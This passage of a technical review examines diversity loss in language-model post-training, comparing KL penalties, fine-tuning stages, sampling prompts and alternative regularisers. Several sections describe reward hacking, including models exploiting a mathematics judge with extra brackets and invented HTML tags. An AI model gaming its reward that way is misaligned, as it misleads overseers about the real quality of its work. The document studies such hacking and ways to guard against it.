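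The task of printing 1 or 2 involved no raters. Most runs settled on 1, the more likely answer under the base model, but some settled on 2. An optimum that preserves the base model's odds would never make 2 more likely than 1. A process in which whichever answer gets ahead stays ahead could, so these runs fit the account of Sinha and colleagues better than that of GX-Chen and colleagues, who ran the experiment.

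For models trained on human ratings, the evidence doesn't yet show how much of the sameness comes from typicality bias in the reward and how much from feedback during training. One test would be to skip the training and reweight samples from the reference model by exp(r(y)/β), which approximates the optimum without any feedback. If the reweighted answers were still more alike than the reference model's, the reward would be the cause. Repeating a training run with different random seeds would also help, because typicality bias should favour the same familiar answer every time, while feedback can amplify an answer that gets ahead by chance. Neither could explain variety lost in supervised fine-tuning, which comes before any rewards. When Zhang and colleagues measured the variety of poems from one family of models, more than half of the drop occurred at that stage.

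Researchers also disagree about whether a different divergence would help. Xiao et al. and GX-Chen et al. argue that changing the divergence does not remove the reference model's imbalance. Li et al. (2026), in *The Choice of Divergence*, call that choice a neglected key to preventing diversity collapse, and report better results on mathematics and database queries, whether the model gets one attempt or several. Both positions can be right if ordinary training loses more variety than its optimum requires, because another divergence could then prevent the excess loss while still leaving rare answers rare.

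### Asking for several answers at once

Users can recover some variety without retraining the model. In verbalized sampling, which Zhang and colleagues propose, the user asks for five jokes and the probability of each, rather than for one joke. The user also tells the model to sample from the full distribution, or only from answers with a probability below a limit such as 0.10.

The reasoning is that a collapsed model gives the most typical response to any request. For a single joke, that is one particular joke, but for a set of jokes with probabilities, it is a varied set. Zhang and colleagues prove that such a set can reproduce the base model's distribution if the model's stated probabilities are accurate. They were fairly close in one check, where Claude Sonnet 4 was asked for US states and its probabilities, averaged over ten trials, had a KL divergence of 0.12 from the states' frequencies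 in a large collection of web text.

In example stories that begin "Without a goodbye", direct requests produced three in which a woman called Elara vanishes and leaves her side of the bed cold. Verbalized sampling produced stories about a friend's farewell email, the death of the last star in the universe, and a DJ who collapses in the middle of a song.

Across poems, stories and jokes, the method increased diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 over direct requests, as measured by how much the answers differed in meaning. Larger models gained more. People also compared pairs of outputs on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

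| | One answer per request | Plain list of five | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, the plain list accounts for nearly all of the improvement. For poems and stories, most of it came only with the probabilities.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, found that the probabilities were not needed. They asked models to list all the answers they could think of, with and without a probability for each. Their score adds up the quality of all the different answers and divides by the best possible total. These are the scores for 50 answers:

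| | Open-ended questions, plain list | Open-ended questions, with probabilities | Questions with a fixed set of answers, plain list | Questions with a fixed set of answers, with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 10.0% | 9.2% | 88.6% | 89.8% |
| GPT-4o | 11.0% | 8.7% | 89.8% | 84.3% |

A version closer to the original wording of verbalized sampling scored lower than the plain list in all four cases. The comparison covers only two models, neither recent, and the score rewards quality as well as variety, so it doesn't directly contradict the human ratings of poems and stories. But it suggests that much of the benefit comes from having the earlier answers in the model's context while it generates the next one.

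The success of either prompt also does little to identify what caused the collapse. It shows that the trained model can still produce the other jokes, which is consistent with all the explanations.

Liu and colleagues found that asking for a list of answers increased variety but lowered quality. When they chose among 18 open models at random for each question, asking for one answer at a time gave 13.7 different answers out of 50, with an average quality of 4.9 on a ten-point scale. Asking for all the answers at once gave 27.8 different answers with an average quality of 3.7, and answers later in the list tended to be worse. They therefore consider asking for one answer at a time more suitable when the quality of each answer matters more than variety.

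## What training runs show with and without the penalty

The theories of mode collapse disagree about what the KL penalty does to variety, and most of the experiments behind them use small models or artificial tasks. Full training runs are a harder test. Some researchers have measured variety after each stage, and others have repeated a run with a different β or no penalty.

### Where Olmo 3 lost its variety

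Olmo 3 is a family of open models whose developers released a copy from every stage of training. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared 13 of these copies, each with 7 billion parameters. One is the base model, and the other 12 descend from it in three lineages:

- The Think models reason in writing before they answer. Their supervised fine-tuning used about 2.3 million reasoning examples from two teachers, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO and RLVR followed.
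- The Instruct models answer directly. They went through the same three stages, but their fine-tuning examples came from a wider range of sources, including three generations of GPT models.
- The six RL-Zero models had RLVR applied straight to the base model, with no supervised fine-tuning and no DPO.

The 15 tasks ranged from school mathematics and programming to summaries, stories and questions on which people's values differ. For each prompt, Karouzos and colleagues generated 16 answers, removed any written reasoning and turned each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Semantic diversity is the average distance between pairs of these lists. It is 0 if all 16 answers mean the same thing and near 1 if they have nothing in common.

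The next table gives the change at each stage as a share of the base model's semantic diversity, averaged over the tasks:

| | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | RLVR | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | (none) | (none) | −7% | 93% |

Supervised fine-tuning reduced diversity the most in both lineages that included it. DPO reduced it much more in the Instruct models than in the Think models, probably because the Think models had little diversity left. RLVR changed average diversity only slightly, though on the school mathematics test GSM8K the Instruct model's loss at this stage equaled 37% of the base model's diversity.

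None of these RLVR runs had a KL penalty, so its presence or absence can't explain why the RL-Zero models kept their variety while the other two lineages became narrow. The lineages differ in what happened before RLVR began.

The 93% average is less impressive than it looks, because the RL-Zero models improved very little, and a model that has barely changed keeps its variety automatically. The RL-Zero models solved 50 to 61% of the GSM8K problems at the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model, 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think. The average also hides large losses on open-ended instructions, where three of the six RL-Zero models kept only about half of the base model's diversity.

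The comparison between Think and Instruct is also confounded, because the developers started Instruct's fine-tuning from the Think SFT model rather than the base model. Instruct's 38% loss is therefore what remained after a partial recovery. On the median task, the second round of fine-tuning restored 40% of the diversity that the first had removed. Karouzos and colleagues think the wider range of sources caused this recovery, but they note that retraining a collapsed model may have effects of its own.

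### Better stories, fewer kinds of story

Karouzos and colleagues also used the Vendi score, which is the exponential of an entropy, to estimate how many different answers each set of 16 effectively contained. If the four jokes have nothing in common, a large sample with the reference model's odds of 4:3:2:1 counts as 3.6 different answers, and a sample that contains only the first joke counts as 1.

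For stories, the base model's 16 answers counted as 6.9 different ones, compared with about 2.6 for the final Think and Instruct models. Yet GPT-4.1-mini, as judge, rated their stories above the base model's more than 97% of the time. The RL-Zero models kept nearly all the variety but won only about half of their comparisons.

The Think model's wording became more varied as its stories became more alike in meaning. A measure of distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Someone who read one story from each model would probably choose the trained model's and wouldn't notice how similar its stories are to one another.

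Karouzos and colleagues made the Think models skip reasoning before answering, to test whether it causes the sameness. They conclude that no task regained its diversity, but their scores show an exception in summarisation. On one set of news articles, diversity rose from 0.091 to 0.220, most of the way back to the base model's 0.279. The added variety was probably not useful, since the quality of the summaries fell by 48%.

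### Lost errors and lost variety

A model that stops making mistakes gives more uniform answers, because mistakes differ from the right answer and from one another. Karouzos and colleagues therefore measured diversity on six tasks with checkable answers, both among all 16 answers and among only the correct ones. If diversity also falls among the correct answers, the model has lost some of its ways of answering correctly.

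Suppose training reduces diversity from 0.30 to 0.10 among all answers and from 0.20 to 0.08 among correct ones. The overall loss is 0.20, and 0.12 of it, or 60%, is also present among the correct answers. The other 40% comes from the removal of errors. The measured shares varied widely:

| Task | Share of the loss that persists among correct answers |
|---|---|
| Instructions about format (IFEval) | 83% |
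| Mathematics (three tests) | 57–64% |
| Programming (MBPP) | 38% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | Under 10% |

In programming, most of the apparent collapse was therefore improvement. A measure of meaning may miss differences between programs, so Karouzos and colleagues also compared the structure of correct programs. They report a structural diversity of 0.53 for the Think model on HumanEval and 0.89 for the base and RL-Zero models on MBPP, so the gap may partly reflect the different benchmarks.

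A common way to raise accuracy is to sample many answers and take the most frequent one, which helps only if the samples differ. On GSM8K, this voting raised the base model's accuracy by 24 percentage points and the Think model's by 0.4. Much of that difference arises because the Think model was already right 93% of the time.

A fairer comparison is between an RL-Zero model and the Think model without its reasoning, which both solved about 49% of a set of algebra problems. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as diverse, and it gained 15 points from voting, compared with 7 for the Think model. But voting made every model less accurate on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions.

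### A narrow model as the reference

RLHF usually uses the SFT model as its reference, and in Olmo 3 the SFT model's outputs had already lost much of their variety. A penalty that keeps the policy close to such a model preserves that lack of variety.

Suppose fine-tuning has left an SFT model that tells the first joke 97% of the time and each of the other three 1% of the time. All four jokes still earn the same reward. The next table gives the KL divergence of two policies, measured from the narrow SFT model and from the original model with odds of 4:3:2:1:

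| Policy | From the narrow SFT model | From the original model |
|---|---|---|
| Always tells the first joke | 0.03 | 0.92 |
| Restores the odds of 4:3:2:1 | 1.50 | 0 |

The penalty for recovering the lost jokes is about 50 times the penalty for dropping them altogether when the SFT model is the reference, but it is zero when the original model is the reference. The two penalties have opposite effects on variety because they measure distributional closeness to different models.

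The Olmo 3 runs can't be used to test this directly, because their RLVR stage had no penalty. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that the lack of a penalty may have let the Think model recover answers that earlier stages had suppressed, which would explain its 4% gain in variety. But the Instruct model lost 5% under the same recipe, and there was no run with a penalty for comparison. DPO includes the SFT model in its formula, yet it still removed 23% of the variety from the Instruct models. Including a reference model in the formula therefore doesn't guarantee that the policy keeps even the variety the reference has.

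*When RL Fails after SFT* shows how narrow a model can become before reinforcement learning starts. *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) compares three amounts of supervised fine-tuning on MATH-500, a set of competition problems:

| Fine-tuning | Entropy per token | Solved at the first attempt | Solved at least once in several attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little | 0.281 | 9.7% | 23.4% |
| Moderate | 0.184 | 15.2% | 30.5% |
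| Excessive | 0.024 | 15.8% | 27.0% |

A developer who judged models only by their first attempts would choose the excessively fine-tuned one. That model has almost no entropy left, so a policy that stays close to it can try very little that is new, and reinforcement learning can only reward what the policy tries.

The choice of examples matters as well as the amount. *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026) fine-tuned models on either diverse or similar worked solutions, then gave both groups the same reinforcement learning. The models fine-tuned on diverse solutions generalised better.

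### What happened when researchers changed β

Olmo 3's final training stage uses a program to check outputs. In an earlier study of RLHF, *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) compared the training stages and also varied the penalty. They trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarise Reddit posts, first with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and then with RLHF, using the SFT model as the reference and a penalty coefficient of β = 0.05.

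Researchers drew 16 summaries of each of 500 posts. The RLHF model's summaries of the same post were much more alike than the SFT model's, in both wording and meaning. A third measure, which counts contradictions between summaries, showed no meaningful difference. RLHF also improved quality. GPT-4 preferred the RLHF model's summaries to the SFT model's, even on news articles, which were not part of the training.

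Summaries of different posts also became slightly more alike, so the model was drifting towards one style whatever the input. The reward model alone doesn't seem to explain this. When Kirk and colleagues used the same reward model to pick the best of 16 summaries from the SFT model, the chosen summaries varied across posts at least as much as the SFT model's usual ones, in both wording and meaning.

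They then repeated RLHF with β at 0.01, 0.05, 0.5 and 1, expecting a heavier penalty to make the summaries more varied but worse. The summaries did generally get worse, but they also became less varied.

This result is hard to reconcile with the formula for the optimal policy, in which a larger β moves the optimum towards the SFT model, the more varied of the two. The runs with a heavy penalty therefore probably ended far from their optimum. Kirk and colleagues don't explain why. Training estimates the penalty from individual answers, so one possibility is that at β = 1 the random error in those estimates outweighs the reward.

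Two other experiments found instead that a stronger penalty made output more varied. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) raised the penalty coefficient β from 0.05 to 0.075 with the small model Gemma-2B, and output became more varied but lower in quality. *SuperHF* (2023) tested a supervised alternative to RLHF on LLaMA. With no penalty, the model earned the highest rewards but kept giving nearly the same answer. With a coefficient of 0.35, its answers were about as varied as before this training, and it earned slightly less reward than with no penalty.

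| | Change in the penalty's weight | Variety | Quality or reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | 0.01 to 1 | Fell | Fell |
| *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | 0.05 to 0.075 | Rose | Fell |
| *SuperHF* | 0 to 0.35 | Rose | Fell slightly |

In all three papers, a heavier penalty lowers quality or reward, but its effect on variety differs. The models, algorithms and ranges of β also differ, so whether a heavier penalty increases or reduces variety probably depends on the set-up. A developer can't assume that raising β will make a model less repetitive.

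*SuperHF* also found that starting from an instruction-tuned model widened the range of coefficients that gave both high reward and varied answers. This is consistent with the example of the narrow SFT model, because fine-tuning can make good answers more common without removing most of the alternatives. A model fine-tuned that way is a good reference to stay close to.

### Why many reasoning projects dropped the penalty

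After DeepSeek released its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, many groups tried to reproduce it with RLVR. DeepSeek had used GRPO, which includes a KL penalty. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a survey of these projects, lists six that left the penalty out: Open-Reasoner-Zero, DAPO, Dr. GRPO, SRPO, MiMo and Skywork-OR1.

*DAPO* (2025) drops the penalty as unnecessary because its training has a different purpose from RLHF. RLHF is meant to adjust a model's behaviour without moving it far from its starting point, whereas a model that learns to write long chains of reasoning moves far from it anyway.

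*DAPO*'s argument for dropping the penalty is that a model would move far from the reference model without it. But the penalty is meant to limit that movement, so the argument works only if the movement is safe. To keep it safe, *DAPO* relies on a checking program instead of a learned reward model.

Open-Reasoner-Zero tested the penalty and found that it severely restricted growth in the length of the model's responses and that large-scale training could do without it. The restriction may arise because a penalty summed over tokens grows with the length of the response. If the policy and reference model differ by 0.01 nats per token, a 500-token answer has a log-ratio of 5 and a 10,000-token answer has one of 100. If training subtracts β times this log-ratio from the reward, with β = 0.01, the short answer loses 0.05 and the long one loses 1, which is as much as a correct answer typically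 earns. A penalty averaged over tokens wouldn't have this effect, but it would still discourage kinds of reasoning that the reference model seldom produces.

Skywork-OR1 started from a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. With the penalty, the policy's KL divergence from the reference model soon fell towards zero, and accuracy on the 2024 AIME competition stopped improving much. The developers then removed the penalty.

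Three of the penalty-free projects trained Qwen2.5-32B and slightly outscored DeepSeek's own reinforcement learning run from that model on AIME 2024. DAPO and SRPO reached 50% and Open-Reasoner-Zero 48%, compared with DeepSeek's 47%. The recipes differ in many other ways, so the scores are little evidence of the penalty's own effect. Two other projects, Light-R1 and Logic-RL, kept the penalty and also reported substantial improvements.

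High accuracy also doesn't show that a model's answers stayed varied. DAPO reports a problem with "entropy collapse", in which a model's answers to some prompts become nearly identical early in training. Its developers changed a restraint other than the penalty to prevent this.

In GRPO, raising or lowering a token's probability stops improving the training objective once the change, measured against a recent copy of the policy, passes a set limit. If the limit is 20%, a token at 50% has room to rise to 60%, while a token at 1% has room to rise only to 1.2%. Because this leaves rare tokens less room in absolute terms, DAPO raised the upper limit. Training without a KL penalty can therefore still restrain the policy, but this kind of restraint doesn't tie it to a fixed reference model.

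### Capable and weak starting models

A penalty seems to help some runs and hurt others. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) propose in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* that the quality of the starting model explains the difference. They study planning as route-finding on a map of one-way connections. The prompt names a start and a destination, the model writes a sequence of places, and a program gives a reward of 1 if the route is valid.

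Their first result is about training without a penalty. Suppose the model already finds a valid route every time. Let U be an even split among the valid next steps at some point on the map, and π_t the policy's distribution over those steps after t updates. Wang and colleagues prove that

KL(U‖π_t) ≤ the expected value of KL(U‖π_{t+1})

On average, each update leaves the policy at least as far from an even split as before. Every route earns a reward of 1, so each update favours whichever route the model happened to sample. If two routes stand at 50% each, the next update might make them 55% and 45%, or 45% and 55%. These changes cancel out on average, but either one leaves the split uneven, and nothing moves the policy back towards an even one.

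This mechanism differs from the feedback that Sinha and colleagues describe, which stops when all answers earn the same reward. The theorem is also narrower than its name, "diversity collapse", suggests. Its proof covers only plain policy gradient training, in which a correct answer always counts as 1 in the update. GRPO subtracts a group's average reward from the reward of each answer, so a group with only correct answers produces no update and no drift of this kind.

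With a penalty of weight β, Wang and colleagues prove that training can settle only where each possible next step k has a probability of either zero or

π(k) ∝ π_ref(k) · exp( p(k)/β )

Here p(k) is the chance that the step belongs to a valid route, given how the policy behaves afterwards. The formula is the one for the optimal policy again, applied one step at a time, with the chance of success as the reward.

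Suppose there are two possible steps. One always leads to the destination and the other never does. The table gives the probability of the right step after training:

| Right step under the reference model | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 73% | 88% | 99% |
| 5% | 13% | 28% | 89% |

At β = 0.5, the policy with the better reference model usually takes the right step and the other usually takes the wrong one. Wang and colleagues conclude that the penalty preserves variety and helps a model generalise if the starting model is reasonably capable, but can hinder learning if the starting model is weak.

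That conclusion is their interpretation, and it goes beyond the theorem in two ways. The theorem allows probabilities of zero, so it doesn't rule out a policy that has lost a valid route and never regains it. A model can also be capable without being varied. Olmo 3's Think SFT model was accurate on school mathematics but very uniform, and the formula would preserve that uniformity.

The penalty can limit improvement even when the starting model is strong. Skywork-OR1's starting model already solved 55.5% of the AIME 2024 problems, but it still had a lot left to learn, and the penalty limited its progress.

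To test the theory, Wang and colleagues trained a single-layer transformer on a random map of 100 places. Without a penalty, it reached 100% accuracy on the training pairs and stayed there, while the number of different correct routes it found in 100 attempts kept falling until it had only one for each pair of places. Accuracy on new pairs also began to fall as the variety disappeared. With a penalty, the model kept many routes but never reached full accuracy on the training pairs, and a heavier penalty gave more variety and lower accuracy. These results agree with the theory and with the two experiments in which variety rose with β, but they do not explain the result of Kirk and colleagues.

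### Distance from the starting model and forgetting

Besides losing variety, a model in training can lose skills that the new task doesn't use, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that KL divergence predicts how much a model forgets.

In one study, researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or using software tools, either by supervised fine-tuning or by GRPO without a KL penalty. They also trained a robot-control model to pick up objects. They tried dozens of settings for each method, then tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, truthfulness, programming and instruction following. Reinforcement learning improved performance on the new task and left the old skills nearly unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar performance on the new task but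 weakened the old skills, most sharply when the new task was mathematics.

To look for the cause, Shenfeld and colleagues built a much smaller experiment. A network had to say whether a handwritten digit was odd or even, and it could do so by naming *any* digit of the right kind, so there were many different ways to be fully correct. They measured forgetting on a second task, recognising pictures of clothes. The table shows how much of the variation in forgetting each quantity explained:

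| Quantity | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Forward KL, averaged over the starting model's answers | 96% |
| Reverse KL, averaged over the trained model's answers | 93% |
| Total variation distance | 80% |
| Change in the network's weights (three measures) | 34–58% |
| Change in its internal activations (two measures) | 52–55% |

The KL divergence here is measured on the new task, so a developer can track it during training without testing every old skill. The same curve fitted reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning, which suggests that the effect depends on how far the model moves, not on the training method. For the language models, KL explained 71% of the variation, a weaker but still substantial relationship.

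Reinforcement learning moved the models less than supervised fine-tuning did, even without a penalty. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute this to the source of the training answers. GRPO trains a model on its own answers, which necessarily have some probability under it, while supervised fine-tuning can pull it towards answers it would hardly ever give. They checked this with two further methods. Training only on the model's own correct answers gave results like GRPO's, while training on both right and wrong answers from outside gave results like those of supervised fine-tuning.

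This fits Olmo 3, where most of the loss of variety occurred during training on other models' answers, and little occurred when RLVR started from the base model. It may also explain why reasoning projects could drop the penalty without immediate severe problems, since training a model on its own answers is itself a mild restraint.

Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that, when a program marks each answer right or wrong, an idealised form of policy gradient training converges to the fully correct policy with the smallest reverse KL from the starting model. That policy keeps the starting model's relative probabilities for correct answers, so reinforcement learning would preserve variety among them even without the penalty.

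The theorem conflicts with the drift and feedback that other researchers have found because it assumes an idealized form of training. In the proof, each round discards the wrong answers and fits the policy as closely as possible to the right ones, which preserves the right answers' odds relative to one another. Real training takes small, noisy steps that may not preserve those odds.

The digit experiment also shows that real training falls short of this ideal. Shenfeld and colleagues calculated which set of correct labels was closest to the starting network and used it for supervised fine-tuning. The network forgot even less than it did under reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning had already found the closest solution, there would have been little room for improvement.

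A KL penalty could thus reduce forgetting somewhat further, but Shenfeld and colleagues didn't include one in their runs. They also don't know why moving further on a new task damages old skills, or whether the relationship holds for the largest models.

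## Methods that keep the guard and restore variety

An ordinary KL penalty makes it hard to protect against reward hacking and still get all four jokes. A strong penalty preserves the reference model's lopsided odds, while a weak one lets a tiny difference in reward determine which joke the model tells. Researchers have tried to solve this by changing the penalty's distance measure or the reference model, or by using a different safeguard. Others train for variety directly.

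### Separate weights for likelihood and entropy

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* keeps β as the weight of the KL penalty's likelihood bonus and gives the entropy bonus a weight of its own, α. The best policy under this objective, called Soft Preference Learning, is

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/α) · exp( r(y)/α )

With α = β, this is the usual formula. A larger α flattens the distribution but, unlike a higher temperature, leaves the ranking of whole answers as it was. If the fourth joke earns 1, the others earn 0 and β is 0.1, the optimum is:

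| Entropy weight | First joke | Second joke | Third joke | Fourth joke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.1 (ordinary penalty) | 0.018% | 0.014% | 0.009% | 99.96% |
| α = 0.2 | 1.3% | 1.1% | 0.9% | 97% |
| α = 0.5 | 12% | 11% | 10% | 67% |
| α = 1 | 19% | 18% | 18% | 45% |

But a larger α makes all improbable outputs more likely, including nonsense. Suppose the reference model can also produce a thousand nonsense strings, each with a probability of one in a million, and no answer earns any reward. Nonsense then makes up 0.1% of the output under the ordinary penalty and 34% at α = 2β.

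The trained models did better than this arithmetic suggests. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* used a version of DPO to train Mistral-7B on human preferences, with α up to 11 times β, and the output never became mostly nonsensical, probably because training on pairs of real answers stops well short of the optimum. In nine pairings of a quality measure with a diversity measure, the method gave a better trade-off than sampling from an ordinary DPO model at a higher temperature. It also beat more careful sampling rules in six of the nine.

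Quality still fell when α was large. This may be because the ratings were noisy, with raters of this dataset disagreeing 37% of the time, and a sharper policy filters out some of that noise. In mathematics, ordinary DPO still worked best on easy and medium problems. On the hardest school problems, with 128 attempts at each, Soft Preference Learning outperformed it by 10%.

In *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025) reward rarity only among correct answers, so improbable nonsense gets no bonus. They keep the KL penalty and subtract γ · log π_ref(y) from the reward of each answer that a checking program accepts. At the optimum, the accepted answers have probabilities proportional to π_ref(y)^(1 − γ/β). Setting γ = β makes them all equally likely, as MARA does, and a smaller γ partly evens out their probabilities.

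Their analysis also explains some contradictory advice about entropy. Rewarding rarity among all answers, right or wrong, improved results on Countdown, a number puzzle with many solutions, but worsened them on MATH500, where correct solutions vary less. Penalising rarity had the opposite effects. The full version of their method improved both first-attempt accuracy and success over many attempts, by up to 6.7% on competition mathematics. Like MARA, it relies on the check to reject bad answers.

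### Penalties that punish large ratios

Where KL divergence averages the log-ratio, the chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself:

χ²(π‖π_ref) = (average of π(y)/π_ref(y) over the policy's answers) − 1

Raising the rate of a harmful behaviour from one answer in a million to one in ten produces a KL divergence of 1.06 nats but a chi-squared divergence of about 10,000. The policy that hacks a heavy-tailed reward once in 10,000 answers has a KL divergence of 0.0024 nats and a chi-squared divergence of ten million.

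Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use this property to guarantee an improvement in true reward. They call a reward a proxy if it correlates with the true reward on the reference model's behaviour. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than the reference model's. A short calculation shows why chi-squared divergence suits this definition:

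1. Measure both rewards in standard deviations under the reference model, and let ρ be their correlation there. The proxy is then ρ times the true reward plus an error with a standard deviation of √(1 − ρ²).
2. Moving from the reference model to the policy can change the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation times √χ².
3. Errors can therefore explain at most √((1 − ρ²) · χ²) of the proxy's gain. Whatever gain is left, divided by ρ, is a guaranteed gain in true reward.

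For example, with ρ = 0.8 and χ² = 0.25, errors can account for a proxy gain of at most 0.3. If the proxy rises by 0.4, the true reward must rise by at least 0.125. A limit on KL can't guarantee this, as the heavy-tailed example shows.

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the penalty also prevents the optimal policy from giving any answer more than 1 + 1/(2β) times its probability under the reference model. At β = 0.1 that is a factor of 6, compared with up to 22,000 under a KL penalty. As with a quantilizer, the limit restricts excellent rare answers as much as harmful ones.

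A chi-squared penalty does little for variety among equally good answers, because those that remain keep the same relative odds as under the reference model. A weak chi-squared penalty can also remove answers completely, which a KL penalty can't. If the fourth of four jokes earns a reward of 1, the optimal policy produces it 55% of the time at β = 0.1, but below β = 0.05 the policy never produces the other three.

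Laidlaw and colleagues tested their approach on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose regulation and RLHF. Chi-squared penalties were generally less sensitive to the choice of weight than KL penalties and often led to higher true reward. They also had the penalty compare the situations a policy ends up in instead of the actions it chooses, because one unusual action can lead to very different situations. This requires an extra network to estimate the divergence. For a chatbot, the two comparisons are equivalent if its whole answer to a prompt counts as one action.

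Huang and colleagues also proposed a chi-squared penalty in 2024, for a relative of DPO. Laidlaw and colleagues describe that work as mainly theoretical.

### A reference model that moves

In a long training run, a fixed reference model can hold the policy back, as it did for Skywork-OR1. ProRL, a 2025 method for prolonged reinforcement learning, replaced the reference model with the current policy when the reward stopped rising, then continued training. This was meant to stop the KL penalty from overwhelming the reward.

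In theory, resets steadily use up the penalty's protection. Ackermann and colleagues show that if each round of training reaches its optimum, the policy after k rounds is

π_k(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp( k · r(y)/β )

where π_ref is the original reference model. This is the optimum for a single penalty of weight β/k, so ten rounds at β = 1 lead to the same policy as one round at β = 0.1.

In *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, He, Qu and colleagues (2026) penalize a weighted sum of two KL divergences, with weight α on divergence from the initial model π_0 and 1−α on divergence from the current policy π_t. They prove that this is equivalent to a single KL penalty towards a blend of the two models, proportional to π_0(y)^α · π_t(y)^(1−α).

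Because the blend always includes the initial model, the policy can't drift without limit. If every round reaches its optimum, the policy settles where a single penalty of weight α · β towards the initial model would put it. With β = 1, α = 0.5 and a reward of 1 for the fourth joke, its share develops as follows:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 5 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reference model | 23% | 23% | 23% | 23% | 23% |
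| Dual penalty | 23% | 33% | 39% | 44% | 45% |
| Reset after every round | 23% | 45% | 69% | 94% | 99.96% |

With resets, the penalty limits only how far the policy moves in each round. This gives a developer time to notice reward hacking, but hacking can still build up over several rounds. A reset can even protect a fault that the policy already has, such as mentioning goblins or telling mostly one joke, because the new reference model has it too and the penalty then discourages the policy from returning to its earlier behavior.

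Experiments were kinder to resets than this theory. Ackermann and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts, used a larger reward model as the gold reward, and reset the reference every 200 steps. These are the shares of comparisons with a reference summary that each model won:

| | Pythia 1B | Pythia 2.8B | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reference model | 62.2% | 68.5% | 54.1% | 82.5% |
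| Reference resets | 78.1% | 76.4% | 70.2% | 82.0% |

For Pythia 1B, no fixed β matched the resets. Lowering β each round while keeping the original reference model didn't match them either, although it has the same optimum as resetting in theory, so the path that training takes must matter. But resets needed many more training steps. On a broader set of chat prompts, they did better than an ordinary penalty for one model size and worse for two.

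He and colleagues think their dual penalty helps because it lets training search a wider range of policies. Standard RLHF penalises distance from the initial model and separately limits how far each update moves from the current policy. As the current policy moves away from the initial model, fewer policies are close to both. In a test of helpfulness, a 72-billion-parameter judge model chose the dual-penalty models' answers over the standard model's in 59 to 60% of comparisons.

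### Steering towards flat peaks

Ackermann and colleagues also tried removing the reference model altogether. Their alternative, gradient regularisation, penalises the squared size of the gradient of the average reward. The gradient is large where a small change in the network's parameters would change the reward a lot, so the penalty steers training away from sharp peaks and towards flat ones. They connect flatness to the accuracy of the reward model in three steps:

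1. Penalising the gradient leads to peaks where small changes in the parameters barely affect the reward.
2. At such a peak, the policy rarely produces two similar answers with very different scores.
3. If true quality changes smoothly, two similar answers deserve similar scores. A large difference between their scores is therefore an error in the reward model.

They also put a minimum on the cost of these errors. Let P be the share of the policy's answer pairs that are similar but have scores more than K apart, and let D be the most by which such answers can differ in true reward. The reward model's loss on the policy's answers then exceeds the lowest possible loss by at least

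2 · ( σ(K) − σ(D) )² · P

where σ is the logistic function, which turns a difference in reward into the probability that a person prefers the better answer. With K = 3 and D = 0.5, the reward model is at least 95% sure of a preference that people share at most 62% of the time. If a tenth of the pairs are like this, the excess loss is at least 0.022.

The proof assumes a policy that chooses from a continuous range of actions, while a language model chooses discrete tokens. Applying it to text also requires a measure of distance between texts. And although the proof shows that sharp peaks imply errors, it doesn't show that flat peaks are correct. If a reward model overrates every answer that mentions a goblin, small changes to the wording won't reveal the mistake.

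In practice, the gradient grew as reward hacking began. Ackermann and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on chat prompts, with a reward model based on GPT-4.1-nano's preferences, and on school mathematics, where a small language model judged correctness. The table gives the share of comparisons won in chat and the true accuracy in mathematics:

| | Chat, 0.5B | Chat, 1.5B | Chat, 3B | Mathematics, 0.5B | Mathematics, 1.5B |
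|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularisation | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

Without a safeguard, models exploited the mathematics judge by adding extra brackets and made-up HTML tags. Gradient regularisation prevented this and outperformed the KL penalty in every reported comparison. It raised the update time from 60 to 150 milliseconds, but generating the answers takes over seven seconds, so the added time hardly matters.

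The KL penalty might have done better with a different set-up. The researchers put it in the loss, whereas Shah and colleagues got more accurate models by putting the K1 estimate of KL in the reward. The researchers also didn't tune the strength of either safeguard on the mathematics tasks.

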